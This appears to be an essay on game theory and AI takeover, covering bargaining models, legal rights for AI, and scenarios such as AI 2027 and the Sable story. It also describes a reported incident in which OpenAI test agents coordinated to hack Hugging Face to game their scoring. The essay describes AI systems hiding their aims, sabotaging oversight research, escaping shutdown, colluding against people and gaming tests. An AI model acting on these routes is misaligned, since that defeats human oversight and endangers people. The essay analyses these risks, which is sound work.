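Humans could try to make themselves more expensive to remove. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked. Losing those chips might hurt the AI badly but leave people able to farm and use their older computers. The threat would work only if the AI believed in it and couldn't disable the system first. It would also lose value as the AI learned to rebuild chip factories quickly, so humans might have to accept a worse deal later. (This is the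 commitment problem again, since nothing would make a stronger AI keep to the earlier terms.)

### Do strong animals avoid fights?

A more hopeful argument comes from evolutionary game theory, which studies what behaviour spreads in a population when the individuals that do best leave the most offspring. In 1973, John Maynard Smith and George Price explained why animals often hold back in contests. In the simplest version of their model, two animals want a resource worth V. A "hawk" fights until it wins or gets hurt, and a "dove" retreats if the other attacks. An injury costs C. When two hawks meet, each gets on average

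(V − C)/2

If V is 20 and C is 100, a hawk that meets another hawk gets −40 on average, so in a population of hawks a dove does better by getting 0. Two doves share the resource and get 10 each, but a hawk that meets a dove gets all 20, so hawks never disappear either. The share of hawks settles at V/C, which here is 20 per cent.

When one animal is clearly stronger, the weaker one can avoid injury by leaving. Red deer stags roar at each other before they fight, and the weaker one usually withdraws. The stronger stag gets what it wants without a fight, but only because the other gives it up.

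Some people who write about AI argue that a misaligned AI would probably cooperate with humans, avoid them or ignore them. They use examples such as the gelada monkeys in Ethiopia, which let wolves hunt rodents among them, while the wolves leave the young monkeys alone. Another example is that people and jellyfish can hurt each other, but swimmers usually just stay away. An AI with greater abilities would be better at finding ways to cooperate or keep out of our way, but also better at killing us, so we can't predict from ability alone which of these it would choose.

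That is a good reply to anyone who thinks a powerful AI would attack simply because it could. But hawks do badly in the model only because an injury sets an animal back more than winning the resource helps it. If an injury loses 10 points and the resource gains 20, hawks always do better. An AI that could beat humans with little damage to itself would be closer to that case. Also, a beaten stag can go elsewhere, but people would have nowhere to go if an AI wanted all the land. And most species that humans ignore use little that humans want, whereas people use a lot of land and energy that an AI might want.

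Others argue that Neanderthals had much to gain from peace as well. Fighting was dangerous for both peoples, and no one person controlled all the modern humans, yet the Neanderthals disappeared. Barnett replies that one case doesn't show that extinction is the normal result when two populations meet. But the Neanderthals may have had peace and died out anyway, which is a different problem for his argument. A peace deal with an AI could stop it from attacking us without stopping it from outbidding us for food and land.

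### Contracts, property and the right to sue

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems three kinds of legal rights before any system is strong enough to ignore the law. AI systems could own property, make contracts that courts would enforce, and sue people who harmed them (tort law). Companies, which aren't human either, already have these rights.

Salib and Goldstein argue that simply promising not to delete or retrain AI systems could still leave people free to make an AI work only for them. In one version of their model, an AI that accepts this gets a payoff of 1,500 and humans get 3,500. If the AI attacks instead, each side gets 1,000, so it obeys. But if humans left it alone, it would get 3,000 by staying peaceful and 5,000 by attacking, so people would be safe only as long as they kept exploiting it.

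This result is also fragile. Humans would have to promise the AI more than 1,000 to make obeying better than fighting. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, that would leave humans with less than 2,999, and they would do better to leave the AI alone and get 3,000. An AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, because humans would gain nothing in return for whatever they gave up to protect it.

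Humans and an AI would both gain from trade. They couldn't rely on a contract not to destroy each other, since there might be no court left to enforce it, but a court could enforce an agreement to swap some computing time for a vaccine. Property rights would let the AI keep what it earned, and the right to sue would protect it from people who threatened to damage it unless it accepted their terms.

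In Salib and Goldstein's model, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each has gained 5,001, more than the 5,000 it would get from a successful surprise attack. Both would then do best by continuing to trade, as long as each expected the other to do the same.

The figure of 1,667 trades holds only if a distant trade is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that without this assumption, more trades would generally be needed, but that is true only if the value of later trades falls slowly. If each trade is worth over 0.06 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to less than 5,000. At one trade a day, that is a fall of about 20 per cent a year. An AI that thought the yearly chance of humans ending the arrangement was higher than that would do better to attack. It could also put captured factories to work, so its gains from an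 attack might keep growing too.

There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a long history of trading. In an experiment they also cite, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But all of these people were human, and none could easily conquer the rest. Even between equals, trade doesn't always prevent war. Britain and Germany traded heavily until they went to war in 1914.

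The main objection to the proposal is that an AI could use its rights to earn money, buy computing power or weapons, and attack once it no longer needed people. Salib and Goldstein reply that conflict would be almost certain without these rights, so the worst they could do is delay it and make it more destructive. This reply depends on their assumption that humans and AI systems start out in a prisoner's dilemma. If people could otherwise have kept control or lived in peace, giving AI systems these rights might create a new danger.

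To reduce the risk, Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems the right to copy or improve themselves without human oversight, and would give them little privacy. The law could also require AI systems to record what they use computing power for, and severely punish even small violations that helped a system become impossible to control. These rules might work on an AI that still had something to lose in court. They accept that neither rights nor rules would restrain an AI that needed nothing from people and could defeat them with almost no losses.

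An AI would also have to trust human governments. If AI systems came to own 95 per cent of the world's capital within a few years, voters would be tempted to tax most of it away. The AI systems might want votes to protect themselves, but a system that could make a million copies of itself could outvote a city. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on political rights. They note that foreign companies keep their property in many countries without a vote, because governments gain more from the companies' business than they would by seizing everything. AI systems could rely on the same restraint only while governments expected to gain more from trading with them than from seizing their property.

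## Would the two sides be humans and machines?

Most models of conflict with AI have two players, humanity and an AI. This simplifies the algebra, but humanity has never had one government or one army, and rival companies build different AI systems. In Butler's *Erewhon*, both sides in the war over machines were human.

### A war between people about machines

In *The Artilect War*, a 2008 paper based on his book of the same name, Hugo de Garis predicts a real war of this kind. He thinks engineers will be able to build "artilects", machines with minds trillions of trillions of times more capable than ours, and that the main political question of the century will be whether to build them. He calls supporters Cosmists and opponents Terrans. A third group, the Cyborgs, want to become artilects themselves by adding computing power to their brains.

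Some of his Cosmists think human concerns are trivial compared with the scale of the universe, and treat building artilects as a religion for scientists. The Terrans fear that artilects will see people as pests and wipe them out. As household robots get cleverer every year, people start murdering the heads of AI companies and burning down robot factories. The Terrans realise that they can win only before artilects exist, so they seize control of the world government that de Garis expects by the middle of the century and begin killing Cosmists and Cyborgs. But the Cosmists have seen this coming and armed themselves, and the war kills billions.

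The Terrans reason like a declining power in the bargaining model, which attacks because it expects to be too weak later. They attack people because the machines they fear don't exist yet. De Garis doesn't explain why the two camps couldn't make a deal. He treats the choice as all or nothing, but the camps could agree to allow machines up to some level of ability and ban anything beyond it. The Terrans would need to check that nobody was secretly building something more capable, which would be difficult. But a ban enforced by inspectors would still be much better for both camps than a war that killed billions.

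He gets his death toll by extending a graph of earlier wars. It shows 1 million deaths for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second. The toll grew 50- to 100-fold in the 130 years to 1945, and the same growth again would give 2.5 to 10 billion deaths by 2075. But many historians think the Napoleonic Wars killed several million people. If the figure was 5 million, the same method gives 0.5 to 2 billion. More importantly, no war since 1945 has come close to the Second World War's toll. Weapons have become far more destructive, but that has also given the strongest countries more reason to avoid fighting each other.

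A toll in the billions would also undermine the Terrans' case for striking first. De Garis has them argue that it is better to kill a few million Cosmists than to risk everyone. Suppose instead that the war would kill 3 billion of the world's 9 billion people and end the danger completely. It would then save lives on average only if artilects would otherwise have had more than a one in three chance of killing everyone. (Someone who also counted future generations might accept the war at much lower odds.)

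De Garis used to end his talks by asking the audience whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk. The vote usually split between 60/40 and 40/60, and he thinks such an even split will make the conflict more bitter. But he also says most people, like him, felt strongly pulled both ways. People who can see both sides are unlikely to start killing each other. De Garis himself doesn't fully belong to either of his camps. *Countdown to Gigadeath*, a critical newsletter essay, quotes a passage from his book in which he says his ultimate goal is for at least part of humanity to build artilects, but he has also said he fears the war will destroy his grandchildren.

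Two of the forces he expects to drive the building of artilects, the money in the AI industry and military rivalry, don't require anyone to be a Cosmist. He thinks the Chinese and American defence ministries can't risk letting each other get ahead. An officer who orders robots because the other country has them may dislike artilects as much as any Terran. If such officers went to war, the two sides would be countries, and both would have machines.

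The Cyborgs make it even harder to divide the sides by species. In an interview with Vice, de Garis imagined parents adding an advanced computer the size of a grain of sand to their newborn's brain, and said the baby would no longer be human. The parents might disagree, and would then presumably fight for their child against anyone who called it a machine.

### People who welcome AI successors

Some prominent people do hold views like those of the Cosmists. Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports a talk in which he made four claims about the future:

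1. There is no global consensus about how the world should be run.
2. People will eventually create true intelligence.
3. It will surpass current human intelligence.
4. Power naturally flows to the most intelligent agents.

Sutton thinks these claims together make succession by AI inevitable, or close to it. The fourth claim has the same gap as Turing's "therefore", because intelligence is only one source of power. The first claim is true but may not be enough to support his conclusion. Countries that disagree about almost everything have still signed treaties against chemical weapons, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips.

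Unlike de Garis, Sutton doesn't expect or want a war. The summary of another of his talks, *The future of AI*, calls AI the next big step in the development of the universe and says that people should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He wants people and AI systems to cooperate without any central authority. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he has also argued that keeping powerful AI systems as slaves would be wrong, and that systems held in an inferior position might eventually assert themselves as our successors. So he agrees with the Cosmists about building the machines, but he thinks trying to control them would create two sides. But if he is also right that power flows to the most intelligent, it is hard to see how cooperation would protect people.

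Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, in a remark quoted in *Countdown to Gigadeath*, has asked why humanity should stop at its present stage when it evolves so slowly. But he added that people need superintelligence to deal with problems they can't solve themselves, which is a reason a Terran could share. Other supporters of succession care a great deal about what kind of machine takes over. Daniel Faggella, in *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, interviewed Sutton for a series about how to define and create a "worthy successor". Even people who welcome succession might therefore take up arms against an AI they consider unworthy.

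Opponents of superintelligence are also a mixed group. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing it. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. A true Terran would want a permanent ban, but the statement asked for one that would end once there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be built safely, and strong public support for building it.

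People's views on succession by AI don't predict very well what they will do. In *Life 3.0*, Max Tegmark describes an argument in which Larry Page, a founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of being "speciesist" for favouring humans over digital minds. Musk accepted the label, then helped to found OpenAI and later started xAI. People who think someone will build superintelligence anyway may want to build it before the people they trust least. De Garis's scheme has no camp for people who oppose succession by AI but are building AI themselves, though many people now working at AI companies would probably describe themselves that way.

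### Humans with AI against humans with AI

Armies are planning to use people and machines together. *Countdown to Gigadeath* quotes a 2021 paper in which the UK's Ministry of Defence predicts that future military advantage will depend on "human-machine teams". A war between two such armies could be large and violent, and the combined competence of each side's people and machines might decide it, so a country with slightly worse AI but much better officers might win.

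Kokotajlo suggests that an AI takeover could begin with a war in which humans with AI advisers defeat humans without them. By the end, the advisers have become the real rulers, and they use the people who obey them to put down rebellions by those who don't. He doesn't describe how the advisers would gain this power, but one way is through promotions. Suppose generals who follow their AI's advice usually win and those who ignore it usually lose. The government promotes the first group and dismisses the second. After several years of war, nearly everyone in command has got there by doing what the AI recommended. If the AI has had aims of its own all along, it can now pursue them through people who have stopped checking its advice.

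For most of that time, the war would be between two groups of humans. The winners might not realise there was another side until after they had won, much as the Tlaxcaltecs learned what Spain wanted only after the Aztecs had fallen. But the story depends on the AI hiding its aims for years, and on nobody in the winning army wanting to limit the AI's influence. An officer who lost his job for ignoring the AI, for example, would have a reason to look for evidence against it.

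If both armies had AI advisers, each army could check whether its own adviser was losing the war on purpose. But the armies might have bought their advisers from the same company, so that copies of one system were advising both commanders. If the copies wanted the same things, they might prefer a settlement that suited them over a victory for either employer.

### Would AI systems take each other's side?

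Being copies doesn't guarantee a shared goal. Two copies of a chess program play the same way, but each still tries to beat the other. It depends on whether the goal refers to the copy that has it. If every copy wants the world to have accurate rainfall forecasts, they share a goal, and one would let itself be switched off to give another its computer. But they are rivals if each wants its own forecasts to be the best.

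Systems from different developers have even less reason to agree, since their makers and owners want different things. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, models from three companies readily deceived and threatened each other. (He had told them to play opposing leaders, so we can't tell from this what they would do if they could choose their opponents.)

Kokotajlo thinks AI systems could take over even while competing fiercely with each other, because the conquistadors did. He himself objects that the Spaniards' divisions should have let some ambitious local ruler play them off against each other. He answers that the Spaniards were more cunning, and that they were presumably "united in the ways that mattered". The second answer is rather circular, because we know which ways mattered only from the fact that the Spaniards won.

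People could try to do what the local rulers didn't. Suppose humans and two AI systems, A and B, are equally powerful, so any two of them can beat the third and share a prize of 100. If A and B agree to take 50 each, humans can offer B 60 and keep 40. A would then get nothing, so it can offer humans 50 to change sides. Whatever any two of them agree, the third can make one of them a better offer. In this game, the AI systems have no more reason to ally with each other than with humans.

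An alliance of machines becomes more likely if AI systems trust people less than they trust each other. B might then prefer an offer of 50 from A to a promise of 60 from people who could rewrite its goals a year later. But B would need some reason to think A's promises were more reliable.

In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), Anthony DiGiovanni says he thinks advanced AI systems might be able to make commitments that humans can't, because they could let each other inspect how they make decisions. His model builds on a branch of game theory in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before it chooses.

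Programs like these offer a way out of Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both players submit a program that leaves the other alone if the two programs are identical and attacks otherwise. Both get 3,000, the payoff for peace. If one player secretly switched to a program that always attacks, the other's program would detect the difference and attack too, so the first player would get only 1,000. Neither has a reason to cheat. Two human generals can't do this, because neither can read the other's brain.

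Today's AI systems can't do it either. Companies keep the workings of their best models secret, and even their own engineers can't reliably tell from those workings what a model will do. DiGiovanni lists tools for checking such commitments among the things AI systems might develop. If people had the tools too, an AI that was growing stronger could prove to them that it would keep its promises, which would remove one of the main reasons for humans to attack it early.

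Being able to make binding commitments can also cause fights. In DiGiovanni's model, two AI systems, Alice and Bob, want the same resource, and each can bind itself before they bargain. If Alice commits to accepting no less than 50 per cent and Bob to accepting no less than 70, no deal can satisfy both, and they may end up in a conflict that neither wanted. Alice could wait to find out what Bob has committed to, but then Bob could gain by committing first to a high demand. Each might therefore refuse to look at the other's commitment before making its own.

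Alice's and Bob's commitments are fully believable, and by assumption they have no private information in Fearon's sense, so they could fight without either of the problems that he thought mainly explained wars between rational leaders. DiGiovanni's model gives a reason to think that very capable AI systems could go to war with each other. It doesn't show whether they would use such commitments to unite against people, because it has only two parties and leaves out the choices of their human developers.

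### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known case of AI agents acting together against a human organisation happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It had launched tens of thousands of agents, each a separate run of a model with its own task, and had meant to isolate them from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's report gave no number, but the company confirmed METR's, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*.

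The agents mostly wanted to pass their test. Many had tasks that couldn't be done the way the instructions required. They had found another way to get the answers, but they believed the scoring program would reject answers obtained that way. They hoped Hugging Face's computers held information about how the scoring worked. METR used an AI system to sort through the reasoning of 100 agents that joined when the attack was growing fastest, and found that 97 wanted information about the scoring or access to it. The investigators didn't have time to check this analysis carefully. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the scoring program never made the check the agents were worried about, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

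An interest in scoring is very different from an interest in ruling anyone. But 66 of the 100 also showed a broader interest in getting shared infrastructure or login credentials. This is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. Agents with a narrow goal sought general-purpose resources and took them from a company unrelated to their task.

The agents behaved like a group. They divided up the work, took orders from a few coordinators, and some ran experiments to help the others even though this would probably ruin their own chances of passing. One reasoned, "We should obey collective." These sacrifices were often small, since many of the volunteers had almost used up their computing allowance or thought they had already failed. But 21 of the 100 gave helping other agents as a reason for joining the attack. METR found only a handful of agents that considered telling a human what was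 going on, and none that tried. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others couldn't see how to do it.

But the group was far from united. OpenAI writes that the group "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence". Agents got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. Some called the attack unethical and refused to take part. When one proposed emailing a real person to ask for access to data, another vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first agent obeyed.

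About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a single research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI. The incident is therefore evidence that near-identical agents with similar problems will help each other, but not that AI systems in general will. OpenAI had also trained its models to work in teams on some tasks, and it thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of that training. It later found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could cut the rate at which agents attacked infrastructure during the same kind of task more than a hundredfold. We can't infer from one test of one developer's agents, run without the usual safeguards, what Claude or a Chinese model would have done if it had found the message board. METR didn't examine whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

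METR had people and machines on its side too. Three investigators couldn't read more than a thousand long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models whose agents had joined the attack. The investigators didn't catch any of these copies lying, but they couldn't rule out that some had covered for the agents under investigation. They also found that each copy tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

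A more direct test of loyalty between AI systems is to have them choose between humans and machines. In 2025, Walter Laurito, Jan Kulveit and colleagues published experiments in which language models chose between two texts, such as advertisements for the same product, one written by a person and the other by a language model. The models chose the machine-written text more often than human judges did. This may be only a preference for a familiar style, and it is very different from taking sides in a war. It could still affect people. If an employer used such a model to sort job applications, it might favour applicants who had used one to write theirs, and the applicants who lost out would be losing to other people.

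## What would an AI takeover by force look like?

AI systems that sided with each other against people would still need a way to win. No AI has ever tried to take over, so researchers have mostly studied how one might do it by writing scenarios. A scenario can show what would have to go right for the AI systems and whether people would get a chance to fight, but not how likely a takeover is.

### One AI with a decisive lead

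In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough for one actor to take control of the world against all opposition. Even a very large lead may not be enough. From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, but it had few of them at first, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in response to an American attack.

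Bostrom thinks an AI could gain such an advantage by improving itself, with each improvement making it better at finding the next. If it went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a few days or weeks, no other project would have time to catch up. It would then prepare in secret, behaving well while it raised money and developed new weapons. It would act openly only when it no longer needed to hide, perhaps starting with a strike that killed everyone who could resist.

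There is hardly a war in this story, because people don't learn they have an enemy until they have lost. Competence decides the outcome, since the AI starts with no army or money and gets what it needs by being better at research, hacking and persuasion. But how fast it improves matters as much as how capable it ends up. If the same improvement took ten years, other companies and governments could watch it happen and build similar systems.

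### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems might be able to defeat humanity without being cleverer than people, because there could be so many of them. He supposes that they can do anything a skilled person can do from a computer, and that for some reason they work together to overthrow humanity.

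Developing an AI system takes far more computing than running it. Whoever trained the first human-level AI could therefore use the same amount of computing to run a huge number of copies. If training takes T operations and each copy needs r operations a second, the number of copies that could run for a year is

T/(r × 3.15 × 10⁷)

because a year has about 31.5 million seconds. Karnofsky bases his figures on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He takes T as 10³⁰ and r as 10¹⁴, which gives about 300 million copies. That is more than 100 times as many as there are people in the US armed forces, including reserves.

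By September 2025, the largest training run for which the research group Epoch AI had published an estimate had taken about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. With that figure, there are far fewer copies:

| Operations to train | Operations per second for each copy | Copies for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ (Karnofsky) | 10¹⁴ | 300 million |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 10¹³ | 1.6 million |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 10¹⁴ | 160,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 10¹⁵ | 16,000 |

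Karnofsky's number is about 20,000 times the lowest one because he assumes a training run 2,000 times larger and copies that each take a tenth as much computing to run. He imagined human-level AI being built around 2036, after training runs had grown enormously. If it came sooner and took less computing to train, it would start with fewer copies.

The amount of computation needed to run a copy is also very uncertain. The central estimate in Cotra's report is about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Present language models suggest a lower figure. They do about two operations per parameter for each fragment of text, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters and produces 50 fragments a second needs only about 10¹³ operations a second, though it may not be able to do everything a person can.

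Sixteen thousand skilled workers, enough to staff a large company, could do a great deal of harm, but they wouldn't rival humanity in numbers, and the argument requires that they do. However, that figure assumes the copies run for a full year, and training usually takes less time. If training took 100 days, the same computers could run about 58,000 of the copies that are most expensive to run at once, for as long as the computers stayed on. (OpenAI was already running tens of thousands of agents in the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.) Karnofsky also expects the copies to earn money, rent more computers and find cheaper ways to run themselves, so their numbers would grow.

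Karnofsky argues that, to avoid being switched off, the AI systems would mostly behave well until they had somewhere safe to run. This could be servers rented by human allies, or a company's own data centre, where the systems would only pretend to work for the company. He compares this to a revolution, in which people avoid hopeless attacks on the government and then rise up together when they see a chance. He also worries about a world that keeps human-level AI rare, because a single escaped system could spread to the many idle computers.

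A small group could hide much more easily than a large one. A leading AI chip does very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second and uses about a kilowatt, including cooling. Even if every chip ran at full speed, 300 million copies, each doing 10¹⁴ operations a second, would need 30 million chips and 30 gigawatts, nearly as much electricity as the United Kingdom uses. The 16,000 copies in the last row would need 16 megawatts, which one modest data centre can supply. So a population large enough to outnumber armies would probably have to run in buildings people knew about, and rely on people not realising what it was doing there.

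A war fits Karnofsky's argument better than Bostrom's. Karnofsky imagines AI systems building military equipment, defending territory and making deals with governments, and he doesn't say how long the conflict would last. He assumes that each AI is only about as competent as a skilled human, so numbers and resources would decide the conflict.

### A takeover that lasts three years

Kokotajlo and several colleagues published a much more detailed scenario, *AI 2027*, in 2025. In one of its two endings, the United States and China race to build better AI. In September 2027, an American company finds signs that its best system, Agent-4, is sabotaging research that might expose it. The evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese company is only two months behind, so an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's interests.

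By the end of the year, senior officials are talking to Agent-5 for hours every day. It could attempt a coup, but people could probably still shut it down, so it waits. It persuades American generals that China is building terrible new weapons, while the Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Both countries let their AI systems run vast new robot factories. In 2029, the two AIs propose a peace treaty that would replace them both with a single new AI. People think it will look after everyone, but it serves only the goals of the AIs that designed it. In mid-2030, when people are getting in the way of its factories, the new AI kills most of them within hours with biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors.

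In this story, two enormous armies prepare for war but never fight. The takeover lasts nearly three years, with only hours or days of violence. The authors think people probably lost their last plausible chance of staying in control in December 2027, about two and a half years before the attack.

AI 2027 also says that its story would make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. This is plausible for the political part of the plot, because officials already want to believe that Agent-5 is safe and are afraid of falling behind China. Agent-5's power comes largely from the position people gave it. But the rest of the plot requires more than a lobbyist's abilities, since no lobbyist could have designed the new AI or run the factories.

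*AI 2027* was written by repeatedly asking what would happen next, without aiming for a particular ending. This helps make each step believable, but a long chain of believable steps can still be unlikely. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the ones before, the whole story has about an 11 per cent chance of happening. A takeover could also happen in other ways, so the chance of any takeover would be higher than the chance of this one.

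### The story of Sable

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tell a shorter story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). An AI called Sable hides its intentions from the company that made it and gets copies of itself onto other computers. It raises money and finds human helpers, many of whom don't know whom they are working for. Later it secretly causes a deadly epidemic. The survivors need AI to find treatments and to do the work of the people who died, so they give it more computers and robots, and eventually it no longer needs people.

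People in this story fight the disease, and many of them think of AI as their main ally. The attack makes them more dependent on the attacker, which solves one of Sable's biggest problems, since it needs an industrial economy and doesn't yet have its own. But the plan is also risky for Sable, because the epidemic could shut down chip factories and power stations before robots could run them, or investigators could trace the disease to Sable.

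An expert quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* cites *AI 2027* and this book as examples of how people could go extinct "quite quickly". That fairly describes the killing in *AI 2027*, but someone who expected the whole takeover to be quick might overlook the years when people could still have stopped it.

### A takeover with rivals

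Karnofsky doesn't think competition between AI companies would protect us, because their systems could still join forces against people. But some AIs might side with their developers. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores this possibility in a variation on *AI 2027* that gives Agent-4 a strong American rival, Elara-3, whose goals actually match those of its developers.

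When the US government orders a shutdown, Agent-4 escapes. It has already allied with a Chinese AI, and it offers its services to countries that fear American dominance. More than a dozen accept. Tensions rise until Iran attacks an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates. But the two hostile AIs put their chance of taking over at only 10 per cent, and that chance depends mostly on getting people to fight each other. They can't wait for better odds, because Elara-3 is improving faster than they are. After the United States limits its retaliation, they offer to leave Earth alone in return for three-quarters of the rest of the universe, and Elara-3 and the White House agree.

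Three-quarters is a lot to concede to a side with a 10 per cent chance of winning. In the bargaining model, people would concede that much only if they expected a war to destroy at least 72 per cent of what was at stake. The scenario explains the generous terms partly by the deaths a war would cause and partly by the fact that Elara-3 and the humans fear losing everything much more than their opponents do. An AI that cared less about risk could therefore get better terms than its strength warranted.

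The deal might have failed, in which case AI Futures Project expects a world war. The scenario's author says he chose the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to model, so his ending isn't evidence that a deal is more likely than a war.

| Scenario | Is there a war? | How long is the violence? | What decides the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | No, a sudden strike | Probably very short | Technology developed in secret |
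| Karnofsky | Possibly | He doesn't say | Numbers and resources |
| *AI 2027* | No | Hours for most people | Trust built up over years |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | No, people don't know they have an enemy | An epidemic, then a gradual loss of control | Secrecy and dependence |
| AI Futures Project | Two limited strikes, then a deal | Brief | Neither side is sure of winning |

In most of these scenarios, the AI deceives or disables people before they can fight. The writers assume an AI that plans carefully, and such an AI would avoid a war it might lose. If it expected to get stronger, it would wait, and once it was strong enough it wouldn't need a long war. A war is more likely if waiting is too risky for the AI and it isn't sure of winning, as in the Elara-3 story. An AI that planned badly might also start one by mistake.

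The scenarios aren't independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Kokotajlo worked on *AI 2027* and advised on the story that includes rivals, and Karnofsky's essay builds on Bostrom's book.

### Chips, robots and experiments

Many writers on AI takeover say little about its physical side. Bareis and colleagues found that few of the papers they reviewed considered the infrastructure an out-of-control AI would depend on.

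Chips are one such dependence. Most advanced chips come from a single Taiwanese company, which relies on machines and materials from many countries. Suppose an AI killed everyone while it still needed people to make its chips, and a tenth of its remaining chips failed each year. Half would be gone in under seven years, and the power stations might stop much sooner. The AIs in *AI 2027* and the Sable story spend so long at peace with people because they need us to build the things that will replace us.

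Tivy (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Possible and Deadly*, warns that people might have to "fight a war" against an AI to shut it down. He expects AI to stop needing human labour once it controls robots that staff the mines and factories and make all their own parts. He thinks people may enthusiastically help build this system because it would be so profitable. If he is right, the need for human workers would delay a takeover but not prevent it.

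The delay could be long. In *AI 2027*, the new factories make a million robots a month by the end of 2028. If production doubled every six months after that, they would make about 60 million more by the time of the attack in mid-2030. The world has more than 3.5 billion workers. An AI wouldn't have to replace them all, since most human work consists of feeding, housing, teaching and entertaining other people. But it would have to replace everyone who kept its own supplies coming, and it could easily overlook a few of them, such as the people who repair the machines that make spare parts.

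New technology also needs experiments, which don't speed up just because the researcher thinks faster. If physical tests take up a fifth of a weapons project's time, and an AI does the rest a thousand times as fast, the whole project will go only about five times as fast. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 has 300,000 copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, but they speed up AI research only about 50-fold because they run short of computing power for experiments. An AI could get around some of this by running many tests at once or choosing them better, but a large testing programme would be harder to hide than its thoughts.

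### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, led its 2025 study of whether AI could cause human extinction, which he describes in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He and his two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, disease or climate change, and ignored whether it would want to.

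They concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched all 12,000-plus of the world's warheads, because people live in too many places and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland. They considered disease a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Pathogens designed to be deadlier might come close to killing everyone they reached, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find them. Ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone either, but they found that much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable if an AI got huge quantities produced without anyone stopping it.

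In each case, the AI would need four things:

1. the aim of causing extinction
2. control of the physical systems that create the threat
3. the ability to get people to help, and to hide what it was doing
4. the ability to keep going after society had collapsed

Scientific American presents the result as fairly reassuring, because an AI that lacked any one of the four capabilities would fail. But the team set out to defend the claim that nobody could describe a convincing route to extinction, and found two they couldn't rule out. Vermeer accepts that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident. He still opposes halting AI development, because people would lose its benefits to avoid a very uncertain danger.

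The second requirement is demanding. The philosopher Vredenburgh calls risks "decisive" when they come from agents with centralised control over the means of causing a catastrophe, as a few governments have over nuclear weapons. An AI would first have to get that kind of control from the people who have it.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI could take over without killing nearly so many people. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which led the Netherlands to surrender after killing about 1,150 people in a country of 9 million, or about one in 8,000. After gaining control, an AI could take as long as it liked to decide what to do with everyone.

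This is a good objection if the question is supremacy, which may not require any deaths. RAND's fourth requirement might not apply either, because an AI that kept people working wouldn't have to survive without them. But the Dutch surrendered to an army already in their country, after several days of fighting. The Germans then governed with the help of Dutch officials and police, who mostly stayed in their jobs. An AI that could bomb a city but had no soldiers, robots or obedient officials would find it much harder to turn a surrender into control.

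### How easy would a takeover have to be?

An AI that could take over might still decide against it. According to Carlsmith, a rational attempt requires an AI that can make and carry out complicated plans, cares about outcomes far enough ahead for a takeover to help, and prefers the attempt to its best peaceful option. Barnett also argues for the last condition.

A simple way to write the last condition is to let W be the value to the AI of a successful takeover, L the value of a failed one, and B the value of its best peaceful option. If p is its chance of success, it will try when

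p > (B − L)/(W − L)

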